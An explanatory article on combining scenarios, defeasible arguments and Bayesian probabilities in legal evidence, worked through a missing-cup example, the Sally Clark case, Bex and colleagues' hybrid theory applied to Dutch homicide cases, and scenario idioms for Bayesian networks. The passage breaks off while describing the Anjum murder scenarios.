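# Combining scenarios, arguments and probabilities in reasoning about evidence

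## What do scenarios, arguments and probabilities each contribute?

Evidential reasoning uses testimony, physical traces and general knowledge to form a view of what happened or what might happen. Most of the theory developed around criminal trials, where someone has to reach a verdict and a mistake can put an innocent person in prison. Intelligence analysts face the same kind of problem, and so do people who try to judge how dangerous artificial intelligence could become.

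A scenario, or story, is a connected sequence of events that could account for the evidence. An argument is a chain of inferences from evidence to a conclusion, and someone else can dispute it. Probabilities in this field usually stand for degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) explains that although a past event either happened or did not, the available evidence can justify believing in it more or less strongly, and that a number such as 0.7 expresses how strongly.

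Lawyers mostly use scenarios and arguments, while forensic scientists mostly use probabilities, so they easily misunderstand one another. *Arguments, scenarios and probabilities*, by Verheij, Bex and colleagues, reviews several attempts to combine the three. It starts from the observation that criminal fact-finding has no generally accepted standard for telling correct reasoning from incorrect.

### A missing cup

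Suppose a silver cup disappears overnight from a glass cabinet in a village sports club. A neighbour tells the police that she saw Adam, a former treasurer, leave by the back door at about eleven. A laboratory reports that a fingerprint on the cabinet matches his. The police think that Adam, who has debts and never returned his key, let himself in, took the cup and left by the back door. Adam's lawyer argues instead that the caretaker took the cup to sell it, that the neighbour mistook the caretaker for Adam, and that the fingerprint dates from the week before, when Adam helped to polish the cabinet.

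Each account combines a motive, an opportunity, an action and two pieces of evidence into a story that a listener can hold in mind at once. The police can also use each account to decide where to look next. A dealer may remember Adam if he took the cup, and the cup may still be in the boiler room if the caretaker took it. Verheij and colleagues list the usual grounds for preferring one scenario to another: how much of the evidence it covers, how well it fits with what people know of the world, and whether it lacks an expected part, such as the motive for a theft. A rival scenario doesn't have to name another thief, though. Di Bello and Verheij (2018), in *Evidential Reasoning*, point out that an alibi such as "he was at home with his wife" contradicts the accusation without explaining the crime.

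A story can have all these merits and still be false. Verheij and colleagues cite 1981 experiments by Bennett and Feldman in which people believed a well-constructed fictional story more easily than a badly constructed true one. Di Bello and Verheij describe the finding as one about chronology, saying that a false scenario told in a sensible order can persuade more than a true one told in random order, although the order of telling has no bearing on whether the events took place. Debts, a key and a figure at the back door make a better story than a mistaken neighbour and an old fingerprint, and a jury might well accept the first without looking further. Comparing several scenarios guards against tunnel vision, the habit of fixing on one account and neglecting the rest, but it helps less against a persuasive false story, since the best-told account may win the comparison. A pure scenario method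 also has no place for reasons for or against a link inside the story, such as the causal step "Adam had debts, so he stole".

Arguments set out the steps from evidence to conclusion. The neighbour's evidence supports the conclusion that Adam was at the back door, and that supports the conclusion that he took the cup. Each step relies on a generalisation, a rule of thumb such as "people usually recognise someone they know". *Editors' Review and Introduction* (Prakken, Bex and Mackor, 2020) describes generalisations as the glue of an argument and also as a main source of doubt, since they can have exceptions or rest on prejudice.

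An argument can be challenged in different ways. A rebutting defeater is a reason for the opposite conclusion, such as a ticket inspector's memory of seeing Adam on a train at eleven. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the reason and the conclusion. If the lamp over the back door was broken, the neighbour's word is no longer a good reason to think that Adam was there, but the broken lamp is no reason to think he was somewhere else. Theorists also speak of undermining, where the reason itself is false, as when the neighbour never made the statement. A defeater can itself be defeated, for example if an electrician mended the lamp that afternoon.

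The argument from the fingerprint has more hidden steps than the argument from the testimony. For a DNA match, Di Bello and Verheij separate five claims that people often treat as one: the laboratory reports a match, the profiles truly match, the suspect is the source of the trace, the suspect visited the scene, and the suspect is guilty. Laboratories make mistakes, relatives share profiles, traces get transferred or planted, and a person can visit a place without committing a crime there. Writing out the argument makes it clear that the polishing story leaves every claim up to the visit in place and undermines only the step from the visit to guilt.

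Arguing about each piece of evidence separately makes it easy to lose sight of the case as a whole. Adam's lawyer can successfully undercut the testimony and then the fingerprint without anyone noticing that the defence now needs the neighbour to be mistaken, the fingerprint to be left over from earlier and the caretaker to be dishonest, all at the same time. Prakken and colleagues object more generally that argumentative reasoning has no explicit way to build and compare alternative scenarios, which is how people keep an overview of a large body of evidence.

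### Updating the odds

Neither tool fixes how much a broken lamp should count. Probability theory does, through Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use in its odds form. Write H1 and H2 for two rival hypotheses, E for a piece of evidence, and P(E | H1) for the probability of the evidence if H1 is true. Then

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds, P(H1) / P(H2), compare the hypotheses before the evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio, P(E | H1) / P(E | H2), compares how well each hypothesis predicts the evidence. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E), which compare the hypotheses afterwards.

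Suppose an investigator is comparing two hypotheses, that Adam took the cup and that the caretaker did. Because the caretaker is in the building every day, the investigator starts with odds of 1 to 4 for Adam over the caretaker. She puts the probability of finding Adam's fingerprint at 0.8 if he is the thief, since he might have worn gloves, and at 0.04 if the caretaker is. The likelihood ratio is therefore 20, which changes the odds to 5 to 1 in favour of Adam being the thief. For the neighbour's statement naming Adam, she chooses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, a ratio of 3, which raises the odds to 15 to 1. She may multiply the ratios like this only if the two pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis. If a policeman mentioned the fingerprint to the neighbour before she named Adam, the second multiplication partly counts the fingerprint again.

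Now she confirms that Adam did polish the cabinet. His fingerprint is then about equally probable whoever took the cup, so its likelihood ratio drops from 20 to roughly 1, leaving only the neighbour's ratio of 3. The odds become 3 to 4, slightly in Adam's favour. The confirmation is an undercutter because it removes a factor of 20 from the case against Adam without supporting the case against the caretaker.

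Odds of 15 to 1 translate into a 94% probability of Adam's guilt only if nobody else could have done it. Mackor and Prakken, in *On Reporting Likelihood Ratio's of Exhaustive and Non-Exhaustive Hypotheses about Rare Events*, show the mistake of overlooking other possibilities in a recent Dutch prosecution of a couple who had 56 collisions in car parks in 74 months. A forensic expert reported a likelihood ratio above one million. One hypothesis was that the couple had a normal risk of accidents and that many of the collisions had a systematic cause; the other was that they were extremely accident-prone and every collision was a coincidence. Neither covered normal drivers with very bad luck, so the odds between the two hypotheses could not give the probability of either.

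Another error is to confuse P(E | H) with P(H | E), which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in which 5% of unrelated people would match blood from a crime scene by chance. If the prior probability that the defendant is the source was 1%, a match raises it to about 17% by Bayes' theorem, whereas the fallacy would put it at 95%.

The error did serious harm in the English case of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons died suddenly in 1996 and 1998. A paediatrician put the chance of two natural deaths at 1 in 73 million, which he got by squaring 1 in 8,543 as if the deaths were independent. The jury convicted her of murder, and an appeal court later overturned the conviction. The paediatrician was wrong to treat the deaths as independent, and his figure also left out how rarely mothers kill two babies. Mackor and Prakken use illustrative figures of 1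 in 850,000 for two natural deaths and 1 in 1.7 million for a double murder. Both explanations imply that the babies died, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of murder against natural death are 1 to 2. If these are the only possible explanations, the probability of murder is 33%. Comparing the first story with its rival, a habit from the scenario tradition, corrected the calculation.

Nobody measured the 0.04 in the case of the cup. Real cases also lack measurements, and Mackor (2025), in *Bayesian Modelling of Criminal Cases as a Whole*, describes how the Netherlands Forensic Institute handles this. Where data are lacking, its experts report likelihood ratios in words, with "much more likely" meaning 100 to 10,000 times more likely, and they leave the prior to the court. Critics cited by Prakken and colleagues add that a reader cannot tell whether a probability of 50% reflects evenly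 balanced evidence or ignorance.

The theorem also doesn't help anyone think of the polishing. Until someone did, the calculation gave an answer that looked reliable but used a likelihood ratio that was wrong by a factor of twenty.

### A network with three nodes

Multiplying likelihood ratios can give the wrong result when the items of evidence depend on one another. A Bayesian network handles this dependence with a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows mark possible dependence, without forming loops. Each node has a table that gives the probabilities of its values for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Together, the tables determine the probability of every combination of values of all the variables. The arrows often run from cause to effect, but they need not.

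Vlek, Prakken and colleagues, in *Building Bayesian Networks for Legal Evidence with Narratives*, give an example that suits Adam's fingerprint. "Adam left the print" has a prior probability of 0.2, and "the laboratory mixed up its samples" has 0.001. Both point to "the laboratory reports a match", which has this table:

| Mix-up in the laboratory? | Adam left the print? | Probability of a reported match |
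|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 0.999 |
| No | No | 0.001 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.01 |
| Yes | No | 0.01 |

The probabilities of all the ways a match could come about add up to about 0.2004. The ways in which Adam really left the print account for 0.1996 of that, so a reported match raises the probability that the print is his from 0.2 to 0.996. If the laboratory then admits to a mix-up, the match no longer carries any information about Adam, because the last two rows are identical, and the probability falls back to 0.2.

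Before the match was reported, learning of a mix-up would not have changed the probability of the hypothesis about Adam. The two variables were independent and became dependent only when someone observed their common effect, the match. Verheij and colleagues show this pattern in a simple form with wet grass. Rain and a sprinkler are independent, but once a person sees that the grass is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on explains away the rain, making it less probable. The mix-up is also an undercutter, so in the network it returns the probability to its starting value of 0.2 but no lower. A rebutting item, such as a record that Adam was abroad all month, would push the probability below 0.2.

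Bayesian networks can require many probabilities. A node with ten yes-or-no parents needs a table with 1,024 of them for "yes" alone. In *Casing the Joint*, van Leeuwen and Hampson warn that estimates which look reasonable one at a time can combine into a network with implications its makers did not expect. Someone also has to choose the nodes. Vlek and colleagues turned to stories partly because they found that probabilistic methods for legal cases often do not describe how to find the relevant variables.

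### Separate traditions, and what joining them should achieve

The three approaches have different origins. Argument-based analysis of evidence goes back to the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, who published charts of the inferences in trials in 1913. Legal scholars revived his method late in the century, while the philosopher John Pollock worked out a formal theory of defeasible argument without courts particularly in mind. The scenario approach comes from legal psychology. Pennington and Hastie, following Bennett and Feldman, ran experiments on how jurors use stories, and in 1993 Wagenaar, van Koppen and Crombag used the idea to advise courts to compare scenarios and to anchor each one in generalisations that survive criticism. Legal scholars developed a related account, the relative-plausibility theory of legal proof. The probabilistic approach is the oldest, since Bernoulli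 was already applying probability to evidence in 1713. Its modern use in court began with a 1970 proposal by Finkelstein and Fairley, which the legal scholar Laurence Tribe attacked a year later as "trial by mathematics", and DNA profiling then made likelihood ratios routine.

A jury that picks the better scenario is doing something like what philosophers call inference to the best explanation, which means accepting, or at least favouring, the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abduction, most philosophers think people reason this way all the time, but the exact form of the inference and its justification remain in dispute. Explanationism is the view that how well a hypothesis explains the evidence helps to justify believing it. Bayesianism is the view that degrees of belief should obey the probability calculus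 and change by Bayes' theorem. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the two views are compatible.

Researchers combine the three tools in the hope that each will make up for weaknesses in the others. In *To catch a thief with and without numbers*, Verheij rated arguments strongest at representing the contest between two sides, scenarios at representing global coherence, and probabilities at representing degrees of uncertainty and having a settled formal theory. In the case of the cup, the lawyer's story introduced the polishing, the argument showed which step of the reasoning the polishing weakened, and the likelihood ratio showed by how much.

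A hybrid could be inconsistent. Suppose a scenario has five independent events and good arguments make each of them 90% probable. Someone who accepts each event on its argument will accept the whole scenario, yet the probability that all five happened is only 59%. A similar conflict could arise if the best explanation is not the most probable one. Günther and Friedrich argue in *A Bayesian Justification for the Scenario Approach to Legal Proof* that this second conflict is avoidable. They define explanatory power, fit with background beliefs and internal coherence in terms of probabilities, and under these definitions the best scenario is also the most probable. This proves that a consistent interpretation exists, but anyone who thinks that explaining evidence well means more than making it probable can still reject the definitions.

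A Bayesian model of a whole case could also be consistent but unusable. In 2015 the Court of Appeal in The Hague set aside such an analysis, which the prosecution had submitted in the review of the "six of Breda" convictions. The judges saw too little scientific agreement on which findings belong in the analysis and where its probabilities should come from. Mackor thinks the court blamed the method for a problem with its application, because an expert who selects and weighs all the evidence has in effect taken over the judge's role. Her argument defends Bayes' theorem, but whole-case models remain just as hard to build, and she notes that judges regularly misunderstand even ordinary Bayesian reports. Some of the difficulty may lie in the networks themselves. *Events and identity in probabilistic models of legal evidence* uses a real criminal case to argue that they have difficulty representing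 how evidence about what was done and evidence about who did it strengthen each other. Mackor suggests that judges could instead reach a provisional view in the usual way and then check it with a rough calculation, which Dutch practitioners call "Bayes on a beer mat".

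## How can arguments test a story?

An investigator can also combine stories with arguments without using probabilities. Bex, van Koppen and colleagues (2010) developed a logic for this in *A hybrid formal theory of arguments, stories and criminal evidence*. In their theory, stories explain what happened, and arguments connect the stories to the evidence or attack them at particular points.

Their main example is a simplified version of a Dutch case. Nicole Lammers, 20, had left Danny Rijkbloem, 23, under pressure from her parents. A few days later, she and her parents went to his house to collect her things. A quarrel turned into a scuffle, and a bullet hit her father in the head. Rijkbloem alerted the police, but her father was dead by the time they arrived. The prosecution said that Rijkbloem pulled out a gun and shot him. Rijkbloem said that Nicole's mother took a gun from her purse and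 threatened him with it, and that it went off by accident when he pushed her hand away.

### Arguments from evidence

The arguments come from what Bex and colleagues call an evidential theory, which consists of a knowledge base and a set of rules. The knowledge base contains the evidence and some commonsense assumptions. Evidence here means the statement or report itself: nobody can sensibly deny that Nicole made a statement, although what she said may be false. The rules are generalisations such as "if a witness says that something happened, then presumably it did". An argument is a finite sequence of lines, each of which either comes from the knowledge base or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Nicole's statement gives this one:

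1. Nicole testified that she remembers Rijkbloem shooting her father (evidence).
2. She does remember it (from 1, by the rule about witnesses).
3. Rijkbloem shot Mr Lammers (from 2, by a rule that what people remember presumably happened).

Arguments can rebut and undercut one another, and they can undermine an assumption but not an item of evidence. In many logics of argument, an attack succeeds only if it is strong enough. Bex and colleagues left strength out of their definitions, so in their theory every attack is a defeat.

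Rijkbloem testified that he never shot Mr Lammers. His argument and Nicole's rebut each other. Bex and colleagues add four more arguments to show how the dispute can develop. The prosecution undercuts Rijkbloem's argument with the rule that suspects are not trustworthy. An expert in criminal psychology undercuts that attack by testifying that suspects are no less trustworthy than other witnesses. Someone defends the rule by appealing to general knowledge about suspects, and an opponent undermines the appeal by arguing that general knowledge is no basis for reasoning.

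A labelling then determines which arguments are accepted. An argument is *in* if everything that defeats it is out, *out* if something that is in defeats it, and *undecided* otherwise. Nothing attacks the opponent's argument, so it is in and the appeal to general knowledge is out. The expert's argument is therefore in, and the attack on Rijkbloem's trustworthiness is out. The remaining two arguments, Nicole's and Rijkbloem's, defeat each other, so either one could be in and the other out, or both could be undecided.

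The outcome of such a tie depends on the semantics, a rule for selecting among the permitted labellings, which the theory borrows from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. Grounded semantics selects the most cautious labelling, which leaves both arguments undecided. Preferred semantics selects the labellings that accept as much as possible. Here there are two, one with Nicole's argument in and one with Rijkbloem's. An argument is justified if it is in under every selected labelling, overruled if it is out under every one, and defensible if it is in under some but not all. Both arguments are therefore defensible under preferred semantics. Under grounded semantics neither is overruled, since no argument that is in defeats either of them, although Bex and colleagues mistakenly write that both are.

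### Stories from causes

Stories come from a causal theory, which consists of causal rules, hypothetical events and the facts to be explained. A story is a sequence of events, each either assumed or derived from earlier ones by a causal rule. In the prosecution's story, Rijkbloem and Mr Lammers were arguing and Rijkbloem had a gun (both assumed), so he pulled it out, shot Mr Lammers at close range and hit him in the head, and Mr Lammers died. In the defence's story, the two men were arguing and Mrs Lammers had a gun (both assumed), so she pulled it out, Rijkbloem hit her hand, the gun went off, the bullet hit Mr Lammers in the head, and he died.

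A story explains the facts if it includes all of them, is consistent, and never uses two causal rules with the same result. Because of the last condition, analysts must treat Rijkbloem's shot and Mrs Lammers's shot as rival explanations of the death rather than put both into one story. Some of the causal links mean little more than that one event came before another. Bex and colleagues allow this so that people can build a story quickly and argue about the doubtful links afterwards, for instance by objecting that quarrels rarely end in shootings.

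The hybrid theory connects stories and arguments by requiring that each fact to be explained be the conclusion of a justified argument from evidence. Mr Lammers's death easily meets this requirement, but "Rijkbloem shot Mr Lammers" does not, because Nicole's argument for it is at best defensible. The prosecution therefore can't fault the rival story for failing to explain that shot, which is only part of the prosecution's story.

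### Scoring the two stories

Bex and colleagues define five sets with which to judge a story:

- **Evidential support:** the items of evidence from which a justified or defensible argument leads to an event or causal link in the story.
- **Evidential contradiction:** the items from which such an argument leads to the denial of an event or link.
- **Evidential gaps:** the events that no evidence supports or contradicts.
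- **Plausibility:** the commonsense assumptions that support the story by way of an argument.
- **Implausibility:** the commonsense assumptions that contradict it.

In this theory, a story's coherence is how good the story is apart from the evidence, and it covers plausibility, consistency and completeness. A story is consistent if no part of it contradicts another, and an inconsistent story doesn't count as an explanation.

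A story is complete if it has all its parts. Bex and Verheij, in *Legal Stories and the Process of Proof*, specify these parts with story schemes, general patterns of events that a particular story fills in. In their scheme for a murder by shooting, two people are in the same place, and one of them has a motive and shoots the other, who dies as a result. A story is complete relative to a scheme if it fills every slot. The prosecution's story about Rijkbloem would be more complete if it stated that he meant to kill. His own story describes an accident, so it doesn't need a motive for murder. Judging a story incomplete therefore requires a suitable scheme. Vlek and colleagues later applied this group of criteria to Bayesian networks.

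The worked comparison uses three items of evidence: Nicole's statement, Rijkbloem's denial, and a coroner's finding that the bullet in the brain killed Mr Lammers. The coroner's finding supports the causal link from head wound to death, which both stories contain. The comparison also uses two commonsense assumptions. The first, that "people like Rijkbloem threaten with violence at the slightest provocation", supports the step from the quarrel to the drawing of the gun. The second, that most women do not have guns, counts against the defence's story. The table shows the scores Bex and colleagues report next to those that follow from applying their definitions literally under preferred semantics.

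| Measure | Prosecution, as reported | Defence, as reported | Prosecution, literal | Defence, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential support | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Evidential contradiction | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Plausibility | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Implausibility | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Evidential gaps | not counted | not counted | 3 | 5 |

The scores differ because of Rijkbloem's denial. In the comparison, Bex and colleagues count the denial as support for the defence, but "Rijkbloem never shot Mr Lammers" is not an event in the defence's story. Elsewhere in the paper, they use the denial as their example of evidence that contradicts the prosecution. The literal count of gaps assumes that the coroner's report covers both the head wound and the death.

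To compare two stories, Bex and colleagues start with the evidence. A story is worse than its rival if it has less support and at least as much contradiction, or more contradiction and no more support. If the stories are level on both, the same test applies to plausibility and implausibility, and if they are level there too, the story with more gaps is worse. Evidence comes first so that a well-told story can't beat a better-supported one. The two stories are level on evidence in the reported scores, and the prosecution's story wins on plausibility.

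Neither story wins on the literal scores. Bex and colleagues call their ordering total, meaning that it ranks or ties any two stories, but their definition doesn't cover a story with both more support and more contradiction than its rival. The prosecution's story is such a case, and more support wouldn't change that. The full set of evidence in the paper includes statements by both women that Rijkbloem had a gun, and a chemical match between the fatal bullet and rounds from his house. Adding this evidence raises the prosecution's support, but its story still has one contradiction and the defence's has none.

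An analyst can restore a ranking in several ways, all of which put the prosecution ahead. If she declares that "Rijkbloem shot Mr Lammers" and "Mrs Lammers's gun went off" contradict each other, Nicole's statement counts against the defence and the prosecution wins on the evidence alone. If she also enters Rijkbloem's full account as evidence, the two sides are level again and plausibility decides. Under grounded semantics, neither statement counts, so plausibility again decides.

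Checking whether one set of evidence contains the other, instead of counting the items in each, would settle even less. If Nicole and the coroner support one story, and Rijkbloem and the coroner support the other, neither set contains the other. This is nearly always the case when stories rely on different witnesses. Counting gives a result only because it treats every item as equally important, and Bex and colleagues themselves suggest using the ordering as a guide to analysis instead of a hard rule.

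The reported result also depends on what "people like Rijkbloem" means. He was a Surinamese man with convictions for theft and robbery, and the assumption doesn't specify which of these facts is supposed to make him violent. But the theory makes the premise explicit, so the defence can undermine it. This would not be enough to win, since the assumption about women and guns would still count against the defence's story.

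### Questions for a judge

Judges are unlikely to fill in such a table. Bex and Verheij, in *Arguments, Stories and Evidence*, turned the theory into six critical questions, which point to the usual places where a case can go wrong:

1. Is there a clear and specific story about what happened?
2. Does the evidence support the story, and does any of it contradict the story?
3. Are the steps from the evidence to the story relevant and strong, or do exceptions apply?
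4. Is the story itself coherent, and has anyone tested what follows from it?
5. Did anyone search properly for alternative stories, and are there good reasons to reject them?
6. Has the judge weighed the opposing reasons openly?

They apply the questions to the verdicts against Pascal F., whom Dutch courts convicted of murdering his tenant Nadia van der V. In the prosecution's story, Pascal and Nadia disagreed about a washing machine, and he called in sick, shot her with an Uzi and fled in her car. The evidence covers much of this story. A colleague confirmed the sick call, the police found parts of an Uzi in Pascal's room, and in an intercepted telephone call he told his father that he had killed her. Dogs also matched his scent to the car, but scent tests are controversial, so that evidence is doubtful under the third question. The father might have been a biased witness, but the intercepted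 call supported his account.

The fourth question brings out the story's weakest link, the motive, since people don't normally kill over a washing machine. The court of appeal had a psychiatric report saying that Pascal felt threatened by ordinary events and reacted with extreme violence. The court used the report to justify psychiatric supervision, but Bex and Verheij point out that it also makes the motive more plausible. The fourth question also covers the story's predictions. A killer who dragged a bleeding body and then drove off should have left blood in the car, and investigators found blood with Nadia's DNA profile on the door lock and the floor mat. Pascal's alternative story was that he had amnesia and had been kidnapped and taken to Poland. No evidence supported it, and it identified neither the kidnappers nor their motive.

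The questions are easier to use than the formal definitions, but they contain words such as "sufficiently" and "strong" that the definitions don't explain. Two judges could agree on every argument in the case and still answer the third question differently.

Van den Braak and Vreeswijk built the theory into AVERS, a prototype program that lets crime analysts draw stories and arguments as diagrams. The logic and the software developed together, and Bex and colleagues say that tests of the program and informal contact with Dutch police teams helped shape the theory. They argue that laypeople can build and understand such diagrams without mathematical training, which they think is impossible with a proper Bayesian network. Bex later applied the theory to another criminal case in *The Hybrid Theory of Stories and Arguments Applied to the Simonshaven Case* (2020).

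### Stories that attack each other, and stories in law

In the 2010 theory, arguments defeat one another, but stories are compared only by their scores. Bex (2014), in *Towards an integrated theory of causal scenarios and evidential arguments*, treated stories more like arguments by defining attack between alternative explanations. Rijkbloem's shot and Mrs Lammers's shot both explain the death, so each explanation can attack the other just as the two witness statements do. In 2015, Bex presented a fully integrated theory of causal and evidential reasoning. Huf (2025), in *Explanations in reasoning with evidence*, describes it as one argumentation framework that represents all the arguments in a case. This makes it possible to judge stories and arguments by the same method, with less need for a separate scoring rule. Attack alone still doesn't determine which of two explanations is better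 if both survive every other objection.

A court must also draw a legal conclusion from the facts. For this step, Bex and Verheij add legal stories, whose parts are the conditions of an offence. For murder under Dutch law, one person must have killed another, intentionally and with premeditation. Arguments lead from the factual story to each condition, just as other arguments lead from the evidence to the factual story. Unlike a factual story, a legal story must have no gaps, because a court cannot convict someone of murder without establishing intent.

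Bex and Verheij's example is a killing in the village of Wamel in January 1997. Kevin was found shot near two barns, and his friend Sander said that Francis had been there and had quarrelled with Kevin, apparently over a debt of 5,000 guilders. Sander later denied that Francis was present. Nobody could prove who had fired, so the case moved from murder to being an accomplice to murder. The prosecution then had to show that Francis took a significant part in the killing, but not that he pulled the trigger. The courts sentenced him to 13 years. Bex and Verheij call such a move a legal shift. They also warn of legal tunnel vision, where investigators look so hard for proof of premeditation that they overlook the possibility of an accident or a lesser offence.

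The 2010 theory provides a way to choose the best story, but not to decide whether that story is good enough to convict. Bex and Verheij mention that one way to add a standard of proof is to treat a story as proved beyond reasonable doubt only if no coherent alternative is available. This fits the idea that doubt comes from a rival story, though an alibi can also raise a reasonable doubt without one.

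### An asylum seeker's story

Asylum officials often have little evidence besides the applicant's own account. *Evidence Assessment in Refugee Law with Stories and Arguments* (Bex and Bex-Reimert, 2016) examines whether the hybrid theory could work in such cases, and compares it with guidelines from the European Asylum Support Office and an association of refugee-law judges. Its example is an invented applicant, Adnan, who says he fled Aleppo after grenades hit his house. His testimony, his passport and official information about Aleppo support the story, so its evidential support is three. A witness says Adnan never lived in Aleppo, so the story's evidential contradiction is one. If an expert shows that the passport is forged, support falls to two.

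Much of the guidelines' advice matches the theory. Internal consistency, plausibility and sufficient detail correspond to the three parts of coherence, and consistency with outside evidence corresponds mostly to a lack of contradiction. But officials need to be more careful about relying on their general knowledge than in a domestic trial. A European official may find it implausible that a woman doesn't know where her husband has been for six months, but in some cultures wives are not supposed to ask. A very consistent story can also be a warning sign, since some applicants rehearse their accounts with smugglers.

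Other parts fit badly. The guidelines do not include considering alternative stories, which is essential in the theory, and refugee law has no agreed standard of proof for the theory to represent. The decision also depends on what would happen to the applicant after being sent back, whereas the theory was made for past events. Bex and Bex-Reimert think that people can use arguments and stories to reason about future risks too, but say that nobody has explored this in depth. Their study compares concepts, so it gives no evidence that officials who use the theory would decide more cases correctly.

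### Counting without weighing

In the case of the missing cup, the fingerprint was at first much stronger evidence than the neighbour's statement, but the hybrid theory counts each as one item of support. The theory handles Adam's polishing of the cabinet well, because undercutting the argument from the fingerprint removes that item from the count. It handles partial objections less well, because a single attack can only defeat an argument or leave it standing. If Adam had polished the cabinet a year earlier, for example, the fingerprint would be weaker evidence but still worth something.

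The count also depends on how the analyst divides up the evidence. The coroner's argument has two premises from the evidence, that Bob is a coroner and that he gave a certain cause of death, and under a literal reading of the definition both count as support. Bex and colleagues accept that one highly credible and relevant item can outweigh several marginal ones. They suggest adding preferences between arguments, so that the court could rank Nicole's word above Rijkbloem's, but someone has to choose those preferences, and in their view that is a substantive decision that logic cannot settle.

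In *Taking the dialectical stance in reasoning with evidence and proof*, Bex and Walton (2019) treat legal proof as dialectical, a matter of argument and counterargument. They think the main problem lies with probabilistic accounts, which need precise numbers to decide a case. Their alternative adds arguments to Allen and Pardo's version of the relative-plausibility theory, so that fact-finders can compare whole explanations instead of updating on one item of evidence at a time.

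They are right that nobody has a good figure for how often someone like Mrs Lammers carries a gun. But a judge who believes Nicole over Rijkbloem has still made a judgement of strength, and that judgement is harder to check against others in the same case without numbers. Probabilities can also be rough, like the Netherlands Forensic Institute's verbal ranges. In *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism*, Wittlin argues that neither Allen and Pardo's theory nor probabilism has an objective measure of evidential strength, but doesn't consider this a serious threat to the accuracy of either. Bex's own lecture series, *Evidential and Legal Reasoning in AI*, begins with the logic of stories and arguments and introduces probabilities when it turns to their strength.

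## How is a scenario built into a Bayesian network?

With a Bayesian network, analysts can weigh evidence, whereas with the hybrid theory they can only count it. In 2014, Vlek and colleagues proposed that analysts choose the network's variables by starting from the rival stories about a case. The analyst turns each story into part of the network, joins the parts and then adds the evidence. The method relies on idioms, small pieces of network structure that analysts can reuse across cases. Norman Fenton, Martin Neil and David Lagnado had already collected idioms for parts of a case, such as a witness's statement and the witness's reliability. Vlek and colleagues added four idioms for whole stories.

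### From a story to a graph

In the scenario idiom, each event in the story becomes a node that is either true or false. A scenario node stands for the whole story and has an arrow to every event. Events can also have arrows between them, for example from "Adam let himself in" to "Adam took the cup".

If the scenario is true, all its events happened, so each has a probability of 1 whatever the other events are. Half of each event's probability table therefore follows from logic. The other half covers the case where the scenario is false. An event may still have happened in that case, and the analyst has to judge how probable that is. The analyst also has to judge the prior probability of the scenario node, which Vlek and colleagues equate with the scenario's plausibility before any evidence is considered.

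Suppose a scenario contains two events and has a prior probability of 0.1. If the scenario is false, each event has a probability of 0.2, independently of the other.

| | Scenario true (fixed by logic) | Scenario false (judged) |
|---|---|---|
| Event happened | 1 | 0.2 |
| Event did not happen | 0 | 0.8 |

Each event starts with a probability of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. If a camera then proves that the first event happened, Bayes' theorem gives

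P(scenario | first event) = 0.1 / 0.28 ≈ 0.36

The probability of the second event rises from 0.28 to 0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.2 ≈ 0.49, although nobody has found direct evidence for it. Vlek and colleagues call this the transfer of evidential support, and it is what they mean by capturing a story's coherence. Someone who comes home to a broken window and assumes that something is missing reasons the same way.

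The transfer follows from an assumption about how often the events occur together. This network gives a probability of 0.136 to both events happening, but if they were independent, with the same individual probabilities, it would be only 0.078. Putting a scenario node above two unrelated events would produce the same transfer, so the idiom represents a coherence that the analyst already believes in and cannot be used to test whether that coherence exists.

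Proving both events raises the scenario's probability only to 0.74, because both could also happen if the scenario were false. The scenario node must therefore mean something more than "all these events happened", perhaps that they happened as parts of one story. This makes the probabilities set by judgment hard to think about. Vlek, Prakken and colleagues (2013) admitted in *Modeling Crime Scenarios in a Bayesian Network*, which describes an earlier version of the method, that the idiom needs probabilities for some quite abstract connections. But if any one event did not happen, the scenario's probability drops to zero, so it is risky to include details that the story could do without.

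The other three idioms handle detail and competition between stories:

- **Subscenario:** a smaller story replaces a single event. "The burglar broke in" can become "he broke the window and went inside", with its own node at the top.
- **Variation:** one scenario contains several ways in which the same thing could have happened, such as breaking a window, forcing a door or picking a lock. If nothing favours any of the three, the first has a probability of 1/3, the second has 1/2 if the first is false, and the third has 1 if both others are false. Exactly one is then true whenever the burglar broke in.
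- **Merged scenarios:** every scenario node points to a constraint node. This node has one value for each scenario and another, "not applicable", for any combination in which no scenario or more than one is true. The analyst rules out "not applicable", which leaves exactly one true scenario.

The constraint should apply only to stories that cannot both be true. Adam's polishing of the cabinet explains his fingerprint but is compatible with either person being the thief, so it belongs in the network without an arrow to the constraint node. The 2013 version was more lenient because it applied the constraint to hypotheses about guilt and allowed all of them to be false. If the true story is not listed, requiring one of the listed stories to be true repeats the mistake in the case of the car-park collisions.

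Analysts add detail by unfolding, which means replacing events with subscenarios. If evidence bears directly on an event, the event can stay as it is. If there is evidence for details of how it happened, or an investigator could find such evidence, analysts unfold the event and check its parts in the same way. Unfolding adds no new arrows into existing nodes, so the tables already filled in remain valid. Merging two stories can still change these tables, because an event that occurs in both becomes one node with arrows from each.

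### The Anjum murders

Vlek and colleagues tried the method on a Dutch murder case. On Christmas Eve 1997, a timber dealer whom they call Evert Beekman told the police that he had seen the body of Leo de Jager at a boarding house in the village of Anjum. A court convicted the owner, Marjan van der E. The legal scholars Hans Crombag and Han Israëls reinvestigated the case and proposed four scenarios, and Vlek and colleagues modelled two of them.

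In one scenario, Marjan was growing cannabis in her barn and wanted Leo to sign a false contract saying he rented the barn. She drugged him with the sedative temazepam, he signed, and she killed him with a hammer or a stone because he might tell the police. Beekman then helped her move the body. In the other scenario, Marjan and Beekman ran the cannabis business together. Beekman was going to kill Leo in the barn, but a guest, Marga Waanders, brought Leo back to the house. Beekman killed him there later, while Marjan and Waanders were out walking their dogs.

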